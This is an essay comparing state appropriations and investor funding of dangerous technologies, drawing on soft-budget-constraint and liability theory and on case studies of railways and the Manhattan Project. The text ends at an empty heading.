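# Investor Money and State Money in Dangerous Technologies: Speed, Risk, Secrecy and Accountability

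## Two ways of paying, and what economic theory predicts of each

Governments and private investors have been the main funders of dangerous technologies. Governments paid for the first atomic bombs and the Soviet Union's biological weapons. Private investors paid for Britain's railways, most biotechnology companies and the frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Often both contributed. For example, shareholders owned many American nuclear power stations, while the federal government paid for much of the early reactor research and agreed to cover part of the damage from an accident.

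An appropriation is money that a legislature or ministry grants to a public program without expecting a financial return. Investor funding is money that people supply in the hope of a return, either as equity (a share of ownership) or as debt. It includes venture capital, which buys stakes in young companies, and the sale of shares to the public. Economic theory developed since the 1970s gives uneven support to the common view that investors hurry, take chances with other people's safety and drop whatever fails, while governments move slowly, avoid risk and never stop anything. The models that explain why states fail to stop bad projects also apply to rich companies, and theory gives little reason to expect a state agency to be careful.

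### How the money arrives and how it stops

An appropriation begins with a vote or a ministerial decision. In the United States, Congress normally passes one law that sets up a program and a second that allows an agency to commit money to it. That permission often lasts a single year, though funds for construction or weapons can stay available longer. The agency spends the money on contracts and salaries and asks for more the next year. A program ends when the legislature refuses to fund it again or the executive cancels it, but the agency usually survives. Taxpayers bear the loss, and most don't notice because each one's share is so small.

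Founders raise money by selling part of the company or by borrowing at interest. Venture capital funds rarely provide the whole sum at once. They fund a year or two of work, review what the company has achieved, and then decide whether to join another round and at what price. Investors can exit, meaning withdraw from the project, by selling their investment, refusing to put in more money or letting the company go bankrupt. In a bankruptcy, secured lenders collect first and shareholders last. Under limited liability, shareholders can lose no more than they put in.

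All these people chose to pay. A reactor accident or an escaped pathogen also produces an externality, a cost that falls on people who took no part in the decision. The injured can sue a company, but if it goes bankrupt, secured lenders are generally paid first. Suits against a government are limited by sovereign immunity, the rule that nobody can sue a state without its consent. The United States has consented to some suits, but not to those over officials' discretionary policy choices.

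Many large projects mix investor and state money, and the arrangements differ in who loses when a project goes wrong. A state contractor is a private company working for a public customer. If its contract reimburses all costs and adds a fee, the treasury pays for overruns and the shareholders risk little. An indemnity is a promise, often by the state, to pay another party's liabilities. When the state indemnifies a plant, investors keep the profit while taxpayers take on some of the liability for harm. Under a loan guarantee, the state promises to repay the lenders if the borrower cannot, so the lenders have little reason to check how the borrower behaves. Some public bodies, such as municipal power authorities, sell bonds and repay them from charges to customers. They have no shareholders, but they can run out of money much as a company does, because bond buyers can refuse to buy the next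 issue.

### Five questions for comparing cases

A weapons program and a start-up company have little in common on the surface, but the same five questions apply to both.

1. Pace: how fast did the work go, and who wanted it faster?
2. Risk: what dangers did the people in charge accept, and on whose behalf?
3. Secrecy: who knew of the dangers, and what kept others from knowing? States rely on classification, which is secrecy backed by criminal law. Firms rely on trade secrecy, the legal protection for valuable information that a firm keeps confidential.
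4. Accountability: who could call a halt, and to whom did they answer? Company directors normally answer to shareholders. The directors of a public benefit corporation must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose.
5. Failure: when the project failed or hurt people, did the money stop, and who paid?

Funding is only one influence on a project's speed, risk, secrecy and accountability. A government at war will hurry a project whether investors or the state are paying for it, and a strict regulator can slow a company just as a ministry can slow a state laboratory. Economic theory gives a prediction to compare with each case. If two similar projects with different funding turned out differently, each as theory predicts, the funding probably mattered. Something else was the cause if both turned out the same way.

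### Why a single financier keeps a bad project alive

The Hungarian economist János Kornai introduced the idea of the soft budget constraint in 1979 and 1980 to describe state firms in socialist economies. Managers face a soft budget constraint when they expect someone to refinance a failing project rather than close it. Under a hard budget constraint, they expect funding to stop when the project can no longer cover its costs. *Soft Budget Constraint Theories* (Maskin and Xu, 2001) identifies two features of Kornai's account: the firm and its funder renegotiate the financial plan after the fact, and the funder stands above the firm in an administrative hierarchy. Capitalist countries have the problem too. Maskin and Xu cite the American government's bailout of savings and loan banks, and *Understanding the Soft Budget Constraint* (Kornai, Maskin and Roland, 2003) applies the concept to socialist,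 transitional and market economies.

Most early explanations were political: governments rescue firms because they fear unemployment or unrest. Dewatripont and Maskin (1995), in *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies*, showed that a financier who cares only about profit can also end up rescuing bad projects. Take a project with two stages, each costing 1. A bad project returns 1.5, and only at the end, so nobody would start one knowingly. But the financier learns that it is bad only after the first stage, when the first 1 is already spent. Spending another 1 then returns 1.5, which reduces the total loss from 1 to 0.5. The financier therefore continues, and any earlier threat to stop was not credible.

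If several investors hold the money instead, they have to agree who will put in the second unit and how to divide the 1.5. If that bargaining costs them 0.6, more than the 0.5 they would gain by going on, they stop. On this project they do worse than the single financier, since they lose the full 1. The benefit is that a promoter who foresees that investors will walk away, and who would be worse off after an abandoned project than if it had never begun, does not propose the bad project.

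Dewatripont and Maskin mention bargaining trouble as one possible source of this discipline, but their own model relies on supervision. The first bank can raise the odds of recovering something from a bad project by watching it closely, at a cost. If that bank also supplies the second unit of capital, it keeps the whole recovery and so has more reason to watch. If a second bank supplies that unit, it wants a share of the recovery and cannot see how well the first bank watched, which leaves the first bank with less reason to do so.

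Some invented figures show why such a deal fails. Suppose a completed bad project pays 4 if the recovery succeeds and nothing if it fails, and a success probability of *a* costs 2.5*a*² in supervision. A bank that keeps all the proceeds chooses *a* = 0.8 and expects 3.2 minus supervision costs of 1.6, which leaves 1.6. That is enough to justify the second unit of capital but not to cover both units. A second bank that expects *a* to be 0.8 will ask for 1.25 if the project succeeds, so that it gets its 1 back on average. That leaves the first bank 2.75 from a success, and its best choice of *a* drops to 0.55. If the second bank expects 0.55 instead, it asks for 1.82, and the first bank's choice drops to about 0.44. The first bank always supervises less than the second one counted on, so the second refuses to lend.

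Differences in expertise can have the same effect. In *Disruptive Innovation and R&D Ownership Structures of the Firm*, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2020) imagine a drug company and a venture capitalist who share the cost of a gene therapy for heart disease. The project goes badly, and rescuing it would cost 109. Of two possible rescue plans, the right one would return 110 to the partners together and the wrong one 80. Only the drug company knows the likely demand, only the venture capitalist knows the production costs, and each has an interest in misreporting. If they choose without this information, they have a 70 per cent chance of picking the right plan and an expected return of 101, which is less than the rescue would cost, so they liquidate. A single owner who could gather both facts for less than 1 would go ahead. But if the rescue had cost 100, the partners would have gone ahead too,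 so disagreement of this sort prevents only marginal rescues.

The threat to stop funding deters only promoters who suffer when a project is stopped halfway. If they gain even from an unfinished project, Dewatripont and Maskin find, bad projects get funded whether there is one creditor or many. This is a serious limitation wherever a founder can draw a salary for three years, fail, and raise money for another company.

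The argument also depends more on ready cash than on public ownership. In the same paper, the two economists attribute the state's softness to its liquidity, including its power to print money. A corporation with large reserves and its own laboratory resembles a ministry in this respect. A poor local government lacks that liquidity, and Maskin and Xu report an argument that China hardened the budgets of some state firms by passing fiscal authority down to local governments that could not afford to rescue them.

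Politics gives a state another reason to continue projects that lose money. Suppose the second stage returned only 0.5 for its cost of 1, but finishing saved jobs that the government valued at 0.6. A private financier would stop, but the government would continue.

Dispersed money can also discourage valuable long-term projects. Dewatripont and Maskin add a third kind of project, slow but very profitable, which creditors cannot tell from a bad one at the halfway point. Able entrepreneurs who deal with small creditors expect to lose funding for such a project halfway through, so they choose a quick one with modest profits. With large creditors they choose the slow project, and everyone can come out ahead even after paying for some bad ones. Both outcomes are stable, and Dewatripont and Maskin linked the short-term one to American and British finance and the long-term one to German and Japanese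 banks.

### Screening before the start

A funder that cannot commit to stopping a project later can still choose projects more carefully at the outset. Qian and Xu (1998) build a theory of state research on this substitution in *Innovation and Bureaucracy under Soft and Hard Budget Constraints*. In their model, every project goes through research and then development. Cheap projects are then complete, but expensive ones need a third payment. Suppose research costs 1, development 3 and the third payment 3, and expected revenue is 5. A cheap project earns 1 and an expensive one loses 2, but once the first 4 has been spent, it is worth paying another 3 to receive 5. The innovator learns during research which kind of project he has, before the funders do. If he expects several investors to refuse the third payment, he gives up at once and saves them the development money, but if he expects the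 state to pay, he says nothing and carries on.

The state therefore relies on committees and expert reports before it commits. This takes time and leads it to reject good ideas along with bad ones. In an earlier version of the argument, *Innovation and Financial Constraints Centralised and Decentralised Economies*, Qian and Xu (1992) call the other half of the problem "too-late-to stop", and add that a central funder will run fewer parallel attempts at the same goal. That matters most when any one attempt will probably fail. If five independent approaches each have a 20 per cent chance of success, there is a 67 per cent chance that at least one will succeed.

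How much harm this does depends on what the committee can know. Prior screening worked tolerably in aerospace, where engineers understood the physics from the outset, but the science of computing was still new. Qian and Xu use this difference to explain why centralised economies did so badly in computers and so much better in nuclear and aerospace work. For dangerous technologies, this implies that states should do worst where nobody yet knows which approach will work and early trials are cheap.

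The broad evidence for the theory is only suggestive. Guo and colleagues cite Kornai's count of 87 revolutionary innovations made during the Soviet Union's lifetime, 86 of them in capitalist economies. But capitalist economies also have defence ministries and public universities, so the count does not show whether investors or the state paid for those innovations. Guo and colleagues' own data on drug companies are more relevant. Companies that developed no new molecular entity (a drug with a novel active compound) between 1998 and 2018 had about 6 research alliances with outside firms on average, while those that developed at least one had more than 26. However, a bigger company will tend to have more alliances and more new drugs, and the number of alliances does not show whether the partners stopped bad projects sooner.

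One Soviet case partly contradicts the theory. Harrison (2003), in *The Political Economy of a Soviet Military R&D Failure*, used archives to trace an attempt between 1932 and 1939 to power aircraft with steam turbines. Sunk costs did soften the budgets of individual projects, as the theory predicts. But the authorities rationed money across projects, tightened budgets from time to time, and ended the steam work in 1939, a decision Harrison considers timely. A model that Maskin and Xu attribute to Berglöf and Roland suggests a reason. In the two-stage example, a single financier gains 0.5 by finishing the bad project. If the same money would earn 0.7 in a new project, even a single financier would stop. A state with many urgent uses for its money may therefore behave more like an investor than a state with money to spare would.

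### Risks that the owners do not carry

The theory so far has considered only wasted money. Theory relevant to accidents starts from the observation that owners can gain from gambles whose losses fall on others. In *Theory of the Firm*, Jensen and Meckling (1976) give the extreme case of a business in which the owner has staked $10,000. Nobody will lend it $100 million, because the owner would bet on long shots and leave the lenders with most of the losses.

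In a smaller example, a firm owes its lenders 80. A safe plan brings in 100 for certain, which gives the lenders 80 and the shareholders 20. A risky plan brings in 180 or nothing with equal odds, an average of 90. The shareholders then get 50 on average (half of the 100 left after the firm repays its debt), and the lenders get 40. The risky plan is worth 10 less overall, but the shareholders gain 30 because the lenders lose 40.

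Jensen and Meckling expect lenders to anticipate this and charge more or write covenants that restrict managers, so the owner who borrows bears the cost. People who live beside the plant also become creditors of the firm after an accident, but they have no chance to negotiate terms beforehand. The problem therefore persists even in companies that venture capitalists fund almost entirely with equity, because these companies may have few lenders but can still harm their neighbours.

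*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses "judgment-proof" firms, which cannot pay for the full harm they cause, so that liability deters them too little. In Shavell's model, a firm chooses how much to spend on care, *x*, which lowers the probability of an accident, *p*(*x*). If an accident does damage *L*, the socially best level of care minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*L*. A risk-neutral firm with assets *y* smaller than *L* instead minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*y*, because it can lose no more than *y*. The fewer assets it has, the less care it takes, and below some level of assets it takes none. It may also enter a business that it ought to stay out of. Shavell's example is an electric utility with assets of $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

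Now suppose a firm worth $10 billion can gain $2 billion by hurrying, but haste raises the chance of an accident costing $1,000 billion from 0.1 per cent to 1 per cent. Society's expected loss rises by 0.9 per cent of $1,000 billion, or $9 billion. The owners can lose only the $10 billion the firm is worth, so their expected loss rises by just $0.09 billion. That is far less than the $2 billion gain, so they hurry. Fear of liability would hold them back only if they had more than about $222 billion to lose. A rival in the same position adds race dynamics, in which each competitor gains from going faster but bears only part of the added danger. Economists have also modelled this situation for AI companies.

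If a government agency with sovereign immunity took the firm's place, the accident would cost its budget nothing, and the agency would not collect the $2 billion. The calculation leaves out whatever makes its officials hurry, such as a war or a minister's promise, and whatever might make them careful.

The form of liability changes the result somewhat. Under strict liability a firm pays for any harm it causes, while under a negligence rule it pays nothing if it took due care. Shavell shows that a negligence rule can persuade firms to take proper care even when their assets are somewhat less than the damage they could cause. It would do little to persuade the firm above, which would save an expected $0.1 billion at most by slowing down.

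An insurer with full information would raise the premium by $9 billion, and the firm would slow down. But firms with few assets do not want insurance. Someone with $30,000 who insures against a $100,000 claim spends 70% of the premium on losses he could never have paid himself. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, therefore examined requiring firms to have enough assets or insurance before they enter a market. Such rules can improve both the decision to enter and the care taken afterwards, but they may shut out poorer firms whose work is worth doing. Compulsory insurance tends to help when insurers can observe precautions and to weaken the incentive to take care when they cannot. In the $1,000 billion example, it fails because no single insurer has that much money.

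### What a state can ignore, and what a private owner will cut

In 1970, Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind made an argument that seems to justify boldness by governments. They wrote that when the public bears the risk, "the government should ignore uncertainty in evaluating public investments" (quoted in Gardner 1979, *The Arrow-Lind Theorem in a Continuum Economy*). Their reasoning is that spreading a risk among many people shrinks its total burden. The amount a person would pay to avoid a small gamble grows roughly with the square of its size. If *n* people split a gamble equally, each would pay about 1/*n*² of what a single owner would pay to avoid it, so together they would pay about 1/*n* of that amount. A hundred million taxpayers would together pay about a dollar to avoid a risk that one owner would pay $100 million to avoid.

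Under the theorem, a government can disregard only the spread of outcomes around the average, not the average itself. In the example of the hurried firm, the $9 billion of expected harm would still count in full. The risk must also be shared across the public. Fallout lands on particular towns, which bear the harm themselves unless the state compensates them. Lucien Foldes and Ray Rees, in *A note on the Arrow-Lind theorem* (1977), also object that the proof assumes a project has no effect on the rest of the public finances. Many projects do affect them. An irrigation scheme, for example, raises farmers' incomes and therefore the tax they pay.

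*The Proper Scope of Government* (Oliver Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, 1997) compares state and private provision of services when no contract can specify everything that matters. A manager can put effort into saving money, which may damage quality in ways the contract doesn't cover, or into improving quality. A private owner keeps the savings and needs nobody's permission, so he cuts costs too far. A public employee needs approval for changes and keeps only part of the benefit, so he does little of either. The paper applies this reasoning to prisons, where a contractor can save money on guards and their training. It finds public provision better when hidden cost-cutting does great damage and new ideas matter little. With dangerous technologies, such cost-cutting tends to do great damage, but new ideas also tend to matter a lot.

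### The predictions, and where they collide

| | The state pays by appropriation | Investors pay |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | Slow start, few parallel attempts, worst where the science is new | Quick start, many attempts, a preference for early returns |
| Risk | Accidents cost the agency's budget little; care depends on other motives | Too little care once possible harm exceeds the firm's assets |
| Secrecy | Classification hides waste from the funder as well as danger from the public | Financiers demand information; outsiders have no such leverage |
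| Accountability | One funder can halt the work but often gains by finishing it | Investors can refuse the next round; bystanders have no vote |
| Failure | Refinancing; ample means to compensate, weak legal duty to do so | The money stops; victims can collect no more than the firm has |

The row on secrecy is the most speculative, since none of these theories is mainly about secrecy. It draws on Harrison, who lists military secrecy among the conditions that let researchers lobby for money and divert it, and on the bargaining power that Jensen and Meckling attribute to lenders.

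The theories disagree about how quickly the state will fund long projects. Qian and Xu expect it to lag behind investors in new fields. Dewatripont and Maskin expect dispersed investors to avoid anything that pays off late, so the state may be early because no one else has invested. Qian and Xu also expect the state to screen projects cautiously, while Arrow and Lind tell it to disregard risk. These views are compatible because committees screen against waste, and a project can pass that test and still be dangerous.

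The theories conflict most sharply over the hard budget constraint. In the refinancing models, it is an advantage because it ends bad projects, but "bad" means unprofitable, so a dangerous project that is profitable still gets its next round of funding. In Shavell's model, companies take less care as their assets fall. A company that is running out of money and expects no rescue has less to lose from an accident, so a hard budget constraint may make failing companies more dangerous shortly before they close. A public program with a soft budget would not face that particular pressure.

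Whether the program is then safer depends on what causes accidents. If the cause is mainly cost-cutting, Hart, Shleifer and Vishny give reason to expect the public body to do better. If it is haste, an agency with immunity and a deadline has even less to lose from an accident than the $10 billion firm.

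## Railways built by investors and by states

Railways are a useful first case because investors and governments built similar lines in the same decades. The Liverpool and Manchester line, the first to rely entirely on steam locomotives, opened in 1830 and paid its shareholders a regular dividend of 9.5 per cent. Britain also left later lines to private companies, while Belgium's government built lines itself.

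### Britain's Railway Mania

A British railway company needed an act of Parliament, mainly so that it could force landowners to sell, so the miles authorised each year are a good measure of investors' enthusiasm. Odlyzko (2010), in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, gives 91 miles for 1843, 805 for 1844, 2,700 for 1845 and 4,538 for 1846. The figure then fell to 1,354 in 1847 and 8 in 1850. Construction spending peaked in 1847 at about £44 million, or 7.3 per cent of national income, and nearly all of it came from private individuals. Campbell and Turner (2015), in *Managerial Failure in Mid-Victorian Britain?*, cite an estimate of 6.7 per cent.

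Companies never built many of these lines. Parliament authorised 9,397 miles from 1844 to 1847. The track in service more than tripled between 1844 and 1852, but that added only about 5,200 miles. At least 4,200 authorised miles were therefore still not in service in 1852, and more if some of the new track was authorised before 1844 or after 1847.

Part of the hurry came from fear of rivals. In the autumn of 1845 promoters were preparing an estimated 1,263 new railways for Parliament's November deadline. Campbell and Turner compare the established companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma in which all might have done best if none had expanded, but each stood to lose traffic if it alone did not. To measure the competition, they took the timetable guides for 1843 and 1850, removed one stretch of line at a time, and checked whether passengers could still make their journeys by rail. In 1843,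 67 per cent of stretches had no substitute. By 1850 the figure was only 29 per cent. Railway shares had by then lost 66 per cent of their peak value.

In *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania*, Campbell and Turner found very few naive investors, and railway insiders earned no more than other experienced investors. Investors were also warned. *The Times* began attacking the new schemes in July 1845 and *The Economist* followed in October, but Parliament's record year for authorising railways came after both.

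Investment also took a long time to stop. Investors put more into railways in 1850 than in any year before 1845, although they no longer expected much from them. Odlyzko explains that they had already spent so much that finishing a line for a small return seemed better than abandoning it for nothing. Dewatripont and Maskin's single financier reasons the same way, but these railways had thousands of shareholders, which should have made a rescue harder to arrange. One reason it didn't is that having many investors restrains spending only if they are free to refuse further payments, and railway companies usually sold shares part-paid and could demand the remaining instalments later.

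The historians whom Harford (2025) consulted for *Are bubbles good, actually?* were sceptical of the common defence of the Mania, that Britain got its railways even though some investors lost heavily. One of them, Andrew Odlyzko, discusses the waste at length in *The Early British Railway System, the Casson Counterfactual* (2016). The economist Mark Casson had designed an alternative network for 1914 that would have offered the same service with 13,000 miles of track instead of 20,000 and cost about 25 per cent less to build. Casson blamed the waste on the loss of a government railway board that had tried to coordinate the schemes. Parliament ignored about a third of the board's recommendations, and the government disbanded it in July 1845.

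Odlyzko accepts the estimate of waste but doubts that the board would have prevented it. Almost everyone in the 1840s believed that railways would make their money by carrying people between large cities, so they wanted "direct lines" that bypassed the towns on the way. The promoters of the Manchester and Leeds Railway expected an average journey of 31.1 miles, but the actual average was 14.4. The prime minister, Robert Peel, strongly supported direct lines, and the engineer John Hawkshaw argued in 1852 that government planners would have built even more of them. This is plausible if the planners shared the investors' mistaken forecast, but the evidence is mixed, since *The Times* had criticised the board in 1845 for favouring existing railways over direct lines.

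### Belgium and other state builders

Belgium had recently broken away from the Netherlands when its parliament decided in 1834 to build a railway with public money, partly because private capital would almost certainly have been Dutch. The first section opened in 1835, and by 1840 the state had more than 200 miles in operation. Between 1835 and 1840 Belgium opened about 45 miles per million people, compared with about 56 in Britain, based on the 1850 populations in Fremdling (2002), *European Railways 1825-2001, an Overview*.

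The gap between Britain and Belgium widened during the Railway Mania. By 1850 Britain had 476 kilometres of line per million people and Belgium had 208, including some newer private track. Private companies built so much in Belgium after 1845 that the state held only a quarter of the network by 1870. By 1880 Belgium had more track per square kilometre than Britain, but this was largely the result of mixed state and private funding.

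Belgium's quick start counts against the prediction that states begin slowly. But it fits Qian and Xu's narrower point that officials can choose projects well when the technology is understood, because British companies had already shown that steam railways worked. Comparing Belgium with Britain doesn't show how large the effect of public money was, because Belgium was small, flat and densely populated, while Britain was richer and had started earlier.

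Other governments were much slower. French politicians quarrelled over which cities to connect first, and in 1850 France had only 80 kilometres of line per million people. The Dutch parliament rejected state finance for a line from Amsterdam towards Germany in 1838, four years after a promoter had given up a similar private project because he could not find enough subscribers. Fremdling argues that officials in the German states first held up private lines that might divert trade across a border. In the 1840s this rivalry between states sped up construction instead, because each state felt compelled to answer its neighbour's railway with one of its own.

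Bogart (2008), in *Nationalizations and the Development of Transport Systems*, looked for a general pattern across 35 countries and colonies between 1860 and 1912. Over that period private companies' share of the track fell from more than 70 per cent to about 40 per cent, partly because governments bought or seized private lines. Comparing railway growth before and after nationalisation could mislead, since slow growth might itself lead a government to nationalise. Bogart therefore used factors such as legal tradition and limits on the executive's power to predict how much each country would nationalise, then tested whether predicted nationalisation went with slower growth. He assumed that these factors had no other lasting effect on railway building.

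When the share of track nationalised rose by 13 percentage points, annual growth in mileage fell by about 1.3 points. The estimate is significant only at the 10 per cent level, though, and nearly disappears in a simpler model without the prediction step. Slower growth may also have been sensible where companies had overbuilt.

When a government takes over existing railways, it may frighten investors in a way that building new ones does not. *A global perspective on railway inefficiency and the rise of state ownership* (Bogart 2010) found that cost efficiency fell with more nationalisation but rose with more state construction. An earlier draft, *Private Ownership, Nationalization, and the Development of Transport Systems* (Bogart 2007), found that private ownership of new lines was associated with faster growth in rich countries but not in poor ones, and that nationalisation made little difference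 within Europe. These results are some reason to worry about expropriation, but not much reason to think that a state will build slowly.

### Brakes and couplers

On American freight trains in the 1880s, brakemen walked along the roofs of moving cars to turn the brakes by hand, and trainmen stepped between cars to couple them. Air brakes and automatic couplers could remove much of this danger, but companies were slow to buy them. One reason was that railways exchanged freight cars, so the first company to buy new equipment gained little until others followed. An automatic coupler was of little use if the next car had a different type. Courts also tended to hold that workers had accepted the risks of the job, so companies often owed nothing for their injuries. This differs from Shavell's judgment-proof firm, which escapes liability because it has too few assets.

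Trials in 1886 and 1887, hosted by the Chicago, Burlington and Quincy railroad, helped the industry settle on a standard coupler. In 1889 the federal railway regulator published its first national statistics, which showed that coupling accidents had killed about 300 employees and injured about 6,800 in a year. The railway unions strongly supported safety laws, according to the Federal Railroad Administration's *The Federal Railroad Safety Program* (1993). In March 1893 President Benjamin Harrison signed the Safety Appliance Act, which required automatic couplers and air brakes. By then about a quarter of railway equipment had automatic couplers.

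The Act gave companies five years to comply, and the government later extended the deadline. *This Day in Labor History* (2022), on the history blog Lawyers, Guns & Money, presents the delay as a sign of the industry's power. That power probably explains part of the delay, but refitting a national fleet would have taken years anyway.

The death rates below are per thousand workers per year. They come from *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970* and include figures compiled by the historian Mark Aldrich. The row for other American causes is what remains after subtracting deaths from coupling and braking.

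| | 1889 | 1895 | 1901 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American trainmen, all causes | 8.52 | 6.45 | 7.35 |
| American trainmen, coupling | 1.73 | 1.20 | 0.78 |
| American trainmen, braking (falls from cars, overhead obstructions) | 3.25 | 2.44 | 2.03 |
| American trainmen, other causes | 3.54 | 2.81 | 4.54 |
| British trainmen, all causes | 4.26 | 3.22 | 2.21 |
| British trainmen, coupling | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.74 |

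American coupling deaths fell by more than half between 1889 and 1901, and braking deaths by more than a third. The Act doesn't account for all of this, because more than half of each decline came by 1895, before the deadline, though some companies were presumably refitting in anticipation. Meanwhile, deaths from other causes rose. The Act didn't address the lightly built track and scarce signals that caused many American derailments and collisions.

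In the 1870s officials complained that each British railway company was choosing whichever brake system its own officers had invented or owned a stake in. When carriages from different companies ran together, the crew had to use hand brakes. In June 1889 a crew divided an overloaded excursion train on a hill near Armagh in Ireland. The brakes stopped working on the detached carriages, which ran backwards into the following train and killed about 80 people, many of them children. Within three months Parliament passed an act that let the government require all passenger lines to have safer signalling and brakes that come on automatically when a train divides.

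Private companies ran the railways in both Britain and the United States, yet in 1901 American trainmen died at more than three times the British rate, so investor funding can't explain the gap. Denser traffic made solid track and signals more worthwhile in Britain, and the British government intervened earlier over passenger trains. How each country built and regulated its railways seems to have mattered a great deal for trainmen's safety.

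### British Rail before and after privatisation

Britain nationalised its railways in 1948 and returned them to private ownership in the 1990s, which allows a comparison of state and private ownership within one country. The terrain, most of the track and, at first, many of the trains and staff stayed the same. From April 1994 the government split British Rail into about 100 organisations and privatised them. A new company, Railtrack, owned the track and signals and sold its shares to the public, while separate companies ran the trains and contractors did the maintenance.

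*Rail safety and rail privatisation in Britain* (Evans, 2007) analysed almost all fatal accidents from 1967 to 2003, along with the most important non-fatal train accidents. Accidents were already declining under British Rail, so Evans compared the privatised railway's record after 1994 with a projection of the earlier trend. The railway had fewer accidents than projected in every class, but more deaths than projected in collisions and derailments, because of the severity of a single collision at Ladbroke Grove in London in 1999. He found no evidence that privatisation had made the railway less safe. In BBC News' *Rail 'safer' after privatisation* (2007), he estimated that about 150 more people would have died had the earlier trend continued.

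The number of accidents is a better guide to rail safety than the number of deaths, because one crash can kill more people than die in several ordinary years. Access Magazine gives only eight rail deaths from 1990 to 1997, against 38 in the first three years under private management. Two collisions, at Southall in 1997 and Ladbroke Grove, killed 38 people between them. The magazine's count also starts just over a year after a collision at Clapham Junction killed 35 people on the state-owned railway. Evans's long series is therefore much more convincing than the raw count of deaths.

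His method assumes that British Rail's trend would have continued at the same rate, which nobody can know. Some later improvements may also have come from equipment or rules that British Rail had already planned. The government privatised the railway and broke it up at the same time, so the result can't separate the effect of private money from that of fragmentation. Evans later reviewed railway restructuring in several other countries, including Japan and the United States, and again found no sign that it had harmed safety, but he had few studies to draw on. Economists have made a similar comparison for American nuclear plants that changed owners.

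### Hatfield and the end of Railtrack

On 17 October 2000 a cracked rail broke under a train at Hatfield, north of London, and the derailment killed four people. Railtrack had planned to replace the rail the following month. According to an account published by the Evatt Foundation, an Australian research institute, Railtrack would probably have replaced it much sooner if the company and its engineers had been able to agree on a time during the busy summer. Gerald Corbett, then Railtrack's chief executive, later told MPs that "there is a conflict between performance and safety".

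Traffic had made that conflict worse. Train companies added about a thousand services between 1997 and 1999, and Railtrack calculated that every extra 1 per cent of service caused 2.5 per cent more delays, according to Access Magazine. The train companies blamed Railtrack for not investing in new capacity. Hatfield looks like the kind of failure that Hart, Shleifer and Vishny predict when a contract can't specify everything that affects quality. The railway analyst Christian Wolmar argues that privatisation contributed to the crash, and he may well be right. That is compatible with Evans's finding, since a reform can cause one accident and still reduce the total. But a state railway with a crowded timetable must also decide when to close a line for repairs, so the crash alone doesn't show that public ownership would have prevented it.

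Railtrack did not know how many other rails had similar cracks, so it imposed speed limits across the network while it checked. Repairs and compensation to train companies drained its finances. In October 2001 the government refused to keep subsidising it and put it into administration, a form of bankruptcy protection. The shareholders lost control, but the trains kept running, because no government could let the national track close. Railtrack had faced a hard budget constraint, but the state kept paying for the railway. A year later Network Rail, a company without shareholders, took over the track and signals. Official statisticians have classified it as part of the public sector since 2014.

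## The Manhattan Project: speed without a market test

Public and private railways could both earn back some of their cost from passengers, but the atomic bomb's only possible customer was the government that paid for it. The Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first atomic bombs with British help, did nearly all of its work between 1942 and 1945. It relied on public money, but the same government had already funded uranium research for two years with little urgency.

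### From $6,000 to $2 billion

In October 1939, less than a year after the discovery of nuclear fission (the splitting of heavy atoms), President Franklin Roosevelt approved research on uranium. According to the Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010), he did not want to risk Hitler alone having an atomic bomb. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* records the first payment, in February 1940, as $6,000 for graphite and uranium oxide. Wellerstein's *The Manhattan Project* puts all American government spending on fission from 1939 to 1941 at about $15 million, as much as the Army spent on the project every six days in 1944.

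As late as 1943, the government and the chemical company DuPont knew of no American industrial firm that had worked in nuclear physics. A firm could have sold a bomb only to a government, and nobody yet had a practical way to turn a reactor's heat into useful power.

Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran the government's wartime research agency, at first doubted that a bomb was worth the scientists it would take from other war work. In 1941 British physicists helped change his mind by calculating that a bomb needed much less enriched uranium than people had believed, though their estimate later proved too optimistic. That October Roosevelt told Bush to hurry the research but not to start production without further permission, which Roosevelt gave on 28 December 1942.

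A bomb needed either uranium-235 or plutonium as fuel. Uranium-235 makes up less than 1 per cent of natural uranium and is chemically identical to the rest, so it is very hard to separate. Plutonium, a new element, forms when ordinary uranium absorbs neutrons in a reactor. In 1942 the project was exploring four ways to separate uranium-235, as well as building reactors to make plutonium. It dropped centrifuges and built full-scale plants for the other three separation methods. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, recommended skipping the pilot plant for the reactors. By September 1943, when scientists had made about four-millionths of a pound of plutonium, contractors were building a plant at Hanford, in Washington State, to make about a pound a day.

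The duplication helped, though not quite as planned. None of the three separation methods did the whole job well, so the project ran uranium through them in sequence, raising the share of uranium-235 from 0.72 per cent to 0.86, then 23 and finally 84 per cent. In the summer of 1944 scientists at Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bombs, found that plutonium from reactors would go off too early in the simple design they had intended for it. They had to develop a much harder design, implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides. If they had failed, the simple design would still have worked with uranium.

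Qian and Xu expect a central funder to run fewer parallel attempts than investors would, but the Manhattan Project ran many because its leaders feared delay more than waste. If it took two years to learn whether a route worked, a second attempt started after the first had failed would probably have finished after the war.

Most of the money went on making fuel. The separation plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, took 63 per cent of the total and Hanford 21 per cent, while Los Alamos took about 4 per cent. The project directly employed more than 125,000 people at its peak, and about 500,000 worked on it at some point. The first Hanford reactor started in September 1944, and the first test explosion, Trinity, followed on 16 July 1945.

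The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009) compares the bomb with the Moon landings:

| | Manhattan Project | Apollo |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost, 2008 dollars | $22 billion | $98 billion |
| Duration, fiscal years | 5 | 14 |
| Share of GDP in the peak year | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Share of federal spending in the peak year | 1.0% | 2.2% |

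The 0.4 per cent figure applies only to the peak year. *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025), a response to proposals for a similar program in AI, gives it as the annual cost of both.

The Manhattan Project cost $2.2 billion up to 1946, in the dollars of the time. The original estimate was $148 million up to 1944, so the overrun was enormous even allowing for the two extra years. To keep the money coming, its leaders had to persuade only the president and a handful of legislators, whereas a company that missed its budget so badly would have had to go back to its investors several times.

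### What Congress knew

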